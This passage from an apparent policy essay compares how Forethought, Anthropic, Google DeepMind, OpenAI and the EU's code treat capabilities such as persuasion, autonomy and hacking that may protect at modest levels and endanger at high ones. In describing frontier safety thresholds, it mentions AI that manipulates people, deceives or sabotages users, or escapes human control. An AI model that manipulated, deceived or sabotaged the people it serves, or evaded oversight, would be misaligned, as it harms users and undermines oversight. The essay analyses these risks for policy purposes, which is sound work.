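The opposite mistake is to reject a capability that is protective at modest levels because it is dangerous at high ones. Suppose a government fears that hackers could one day take control of thousands of driverless cars, so it bans every car that can brake without its driver. Cicchino found that cars with automatic braking crashed less than cars that only warned the driver. If the braking explains the difference, the ban would cause more crashes while protecting against a danger that comes mainly from much more capable systems.

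The government in this example applied its label to every level of autonomy, but the danger it fears arises in only one part of that range. It could have allowed automatic braking and restricted driverless fleets.

Cybersecurity is a harder example. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its coming Astra model. It noted that such abilities can strengthen defences as well as enable very fast, large-scale attacks. If a government banned all AI tools for finding software flaws, law-abiding defenders would lose them, while criminals could keep using models they had already downloaded. The ban would be a mistake if modest tools protect more than they harm, but nobody has established that they do.

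Giving up a protective capability can also be the right choice if it avoids the capability's dangerous higher levels. When a modest system is easy to turn into a dangerous one, people may be unable to have the first without the second. Persuasion may be like this, since researchers have already made a model small enough to run on a laptop considerably more persuasive.

### How existing schemes sort capabilities

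In *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, the research organisation Forethought recommends limiting capabilities that pose major risks, permitting those that are generally beneficial, and encouraging those that help people deal with the risks from other AI.

AI companies mostly use thresholds instead, and are supposed to add protections when a model reaches a certain level of a dangerous capability. Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4, from July 2026, and Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company was revising it in August, but it still used it to classify Astra in September.

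The EU's code requires signatories to set their own thresholds. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the code is voluntary but helps companies comply with binding rules for general-purpose AI models, which the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce since August 2026.

| Scheme | How it treats persuasion or manipulation | Do ordinary benefits affect the decision? | Do protective effects affect it? | Could it register a risk reversal? |
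|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Not listed | Yes, they can get a capability permitted | Yes, they can get it encouraged | Only if people sort each level separately |
| Anthropic | No separate threshold | Yes | Yes, among the benefits | Possibly in a risk report, but not in the thresholds |
| Google DeepMind | An exploratory threshold | Partly | Partly | No |
| OpenAI | Outside the framework since 2025 | Not in setting the thresholds | Not in setting the thresholds | No |
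| European Commission's code | One of four risks that every signatory must assess | No | Only against harm from the model itself | No |

### Persuasion and autonomy in these schemes

The code has the broadest rules on manipulation. Its appendices, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, define this risk as strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. The other three risks the code lists are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks. For each of the four, a signatory must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached.

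A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if this is likely to cause severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. The company calls the threshold exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage. Its study of manipulation by Gemini 3 Pro included a comparison group without AI (Google DeepMind, 2026), and a test for a risk reversal would need one too.

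The 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover weapons and misalignment but not manipulation, even though fraud and propaganda may need only modest persuasive skill.

OpenAI used to have thresholds for persuasion. The highest was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in 2025 and now deals with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

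OpenAI's reason was that persuasion does not meet the framework's criteria. To qualify for tracking, a capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also have been impossible with the tools of 2021, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The last condition is probably the hardest for persuasion to meet, because false beliefs usually spread slowly enough for people to respond. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi finds the decision unconvincing and argues that the need for society to respond does not excuse OpenAI.

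Anthropic has no threshold for persuasion, but in its recommendations on misaligned AI it says developers will probably need evidence that their models have no tendency to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users. This evidence concerns a model's own tendencies, so a model that manipulated people only when a propagandist told it to could still pass.

These companies leave persuasion off their lists of dangers, or treat it lightly, because they consider the harm slow, hard to measure or a matter for other policies. None has concluded that persuasion reduces risk, so a capability's absence from such a list is no evidence that it belongs in a safety budget.

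The schemes also divide autonomy differently. OpenAI once had a single category for it, but now tracks whether AI can improve itself and only researches whether it can carry out long tasks or copy itself and survive unaided. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems combines ability with permission. It applies to systems that have at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge, and that people rely on heavily and give extensive access to sensitive assets. The code's appendices list the ability to operate autonomously and the level of human oversight as separate items, so a signatory could estimate the effect of each.

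### Whether benefits affect the decision

Of the three companies, Anthropic gives benefits the largest role. Each of its risk reports must explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and if so, why. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision, but the board and the company's trust must also approve it if comparisons with competitors play a major part. The decision is a judgement of net value, so it depends on how much weight those people give to risk.

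Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was originally closer to a limit on risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections.

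Like the argument about stopping too early, this is a claim that holding back can reduce safety, but it doesn't require a risk reversal. Risk could rise with every increase in capability and still be lower if a careful company stayed among the leaders than if it dropped back. Anthropic also promises that if it has a significant lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.

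Under the European Commission's code, a signatory may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, however great the benefits. It must allow a safety margin for errors and for changes such as later improvements in the model. This rule would suit a capability with a net-benefit reversal if society had already agreed how much risk to tolerate. But each signatory proposes its own criteria, so people can still disagree about where the limit should be.

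Google DeepMind is somewhere in between. Its main test is also whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it can accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks. It wants precautions to be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation".

OpenAI's description of each tracked category mentions benefits, such as new cures and better protection for computer systems, but the thresholds depend only on possible harms. If a model reaches the "critical" level, OpenAI is supposed to stop developing it until the company has specified strong enough safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model at that level for cybersecurity, and that the company would release it with stronger safeguards. Constantin estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing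 required. In practice, reaching the threshold led OpenAI to add protections rather than end the project.

### Whether they could recognise a protective capability

The companies' and the EU's thresholds all measure only the danger a model adds. A model below Google DeepMind's thresholds counts as an acceptable risk whether it does nothing useful or prevents thousands of deaths. Google DeepMind sets these thresholds by tracing how a model could cause severe harm, so in the earlier notation they are based on H and mostly leave out P.

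Google DeepMind considers protection when deciding how carefully to guard a model against theft. It recommends a fairly modest level of security for models with dangerous hacking abilities, partly because automated defences could limit the damage from a stolen model. It reasons similarly about manipulation, because society can defend itself. In both cases, the company treats protection as a reason to be less concerned about a dangerous capability, but doesn't ask whether the capability might make the world safer overall.

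The EU code illustrates the problem. It lets a signatory skip some work on a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. One condition, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code, is that the new model must score no higher on relevant capability tests, apart from negligible differences. In Case B, a model at level 2 would meet this condition when compared with a model at level 4, even though total risk is 14 at level 2 and 12 at level 4.

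The code is internally consistent, because it concerns risks that come from the model. In Case B, those risks rise from 2 at level 2 to 8 at level 4. A company following the code could therefore correctly report that the less capable model causes less harm, but it would be wrong to conclude that the world is safer with that model.

Anthropic's risk reports must include an overall assessment as well as one for each threat, so the company could more easily report in them that a capability has lowered total risk. But it is more likely to list the protection among the benefits, as it has done before.

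Forethought comes closest to separating all three effects. It would limit dangerous capabilities, permit those with ordinary benefits, and encourage those with protective effects. It is most worried about AI that can do AI research, because such AI could lead to extremely fast progress. It would restrict the largest training runs if they aimed to automate AI research or could produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, but leave companies free to train other advanced systems. Governments would use grants, prizes or advance purchase agreements to encourage AI that helps with forecasting, policy advice, ethical reasoning, negotiation and education.

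This sorting is mainly by kind of capability. Forethought would like some of the helpful kinds to reach "narrow superintelligence", or performance far better than a human's in one area, before more general or dangerous systems arrive. If a helpful capability has a turning point, it belongs in the encouraged group only up to that level. For example, a modest policy advice system could help officials notice mistakes, but they might be unable to check the claims of a far better one, like the politician in the earlier story who had learned to trust an AI's surprising claims.

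Forethought acknowledges that others might be able to turn permitted models into prohibited ones with a little extra training, but it thinks the helpful capabilities could still justify a small increase in risk from dangerous ones. This is a claim about total risk if the helpful capabilities prevent severe harm, and about net value if they mainly make people richer.

A funder could adapt the scheme by giving each capability a level as well as a group. For policy advice, it might fund systems whose reasoning a trained official can check, but ask for new evidence before funding anything more capable.
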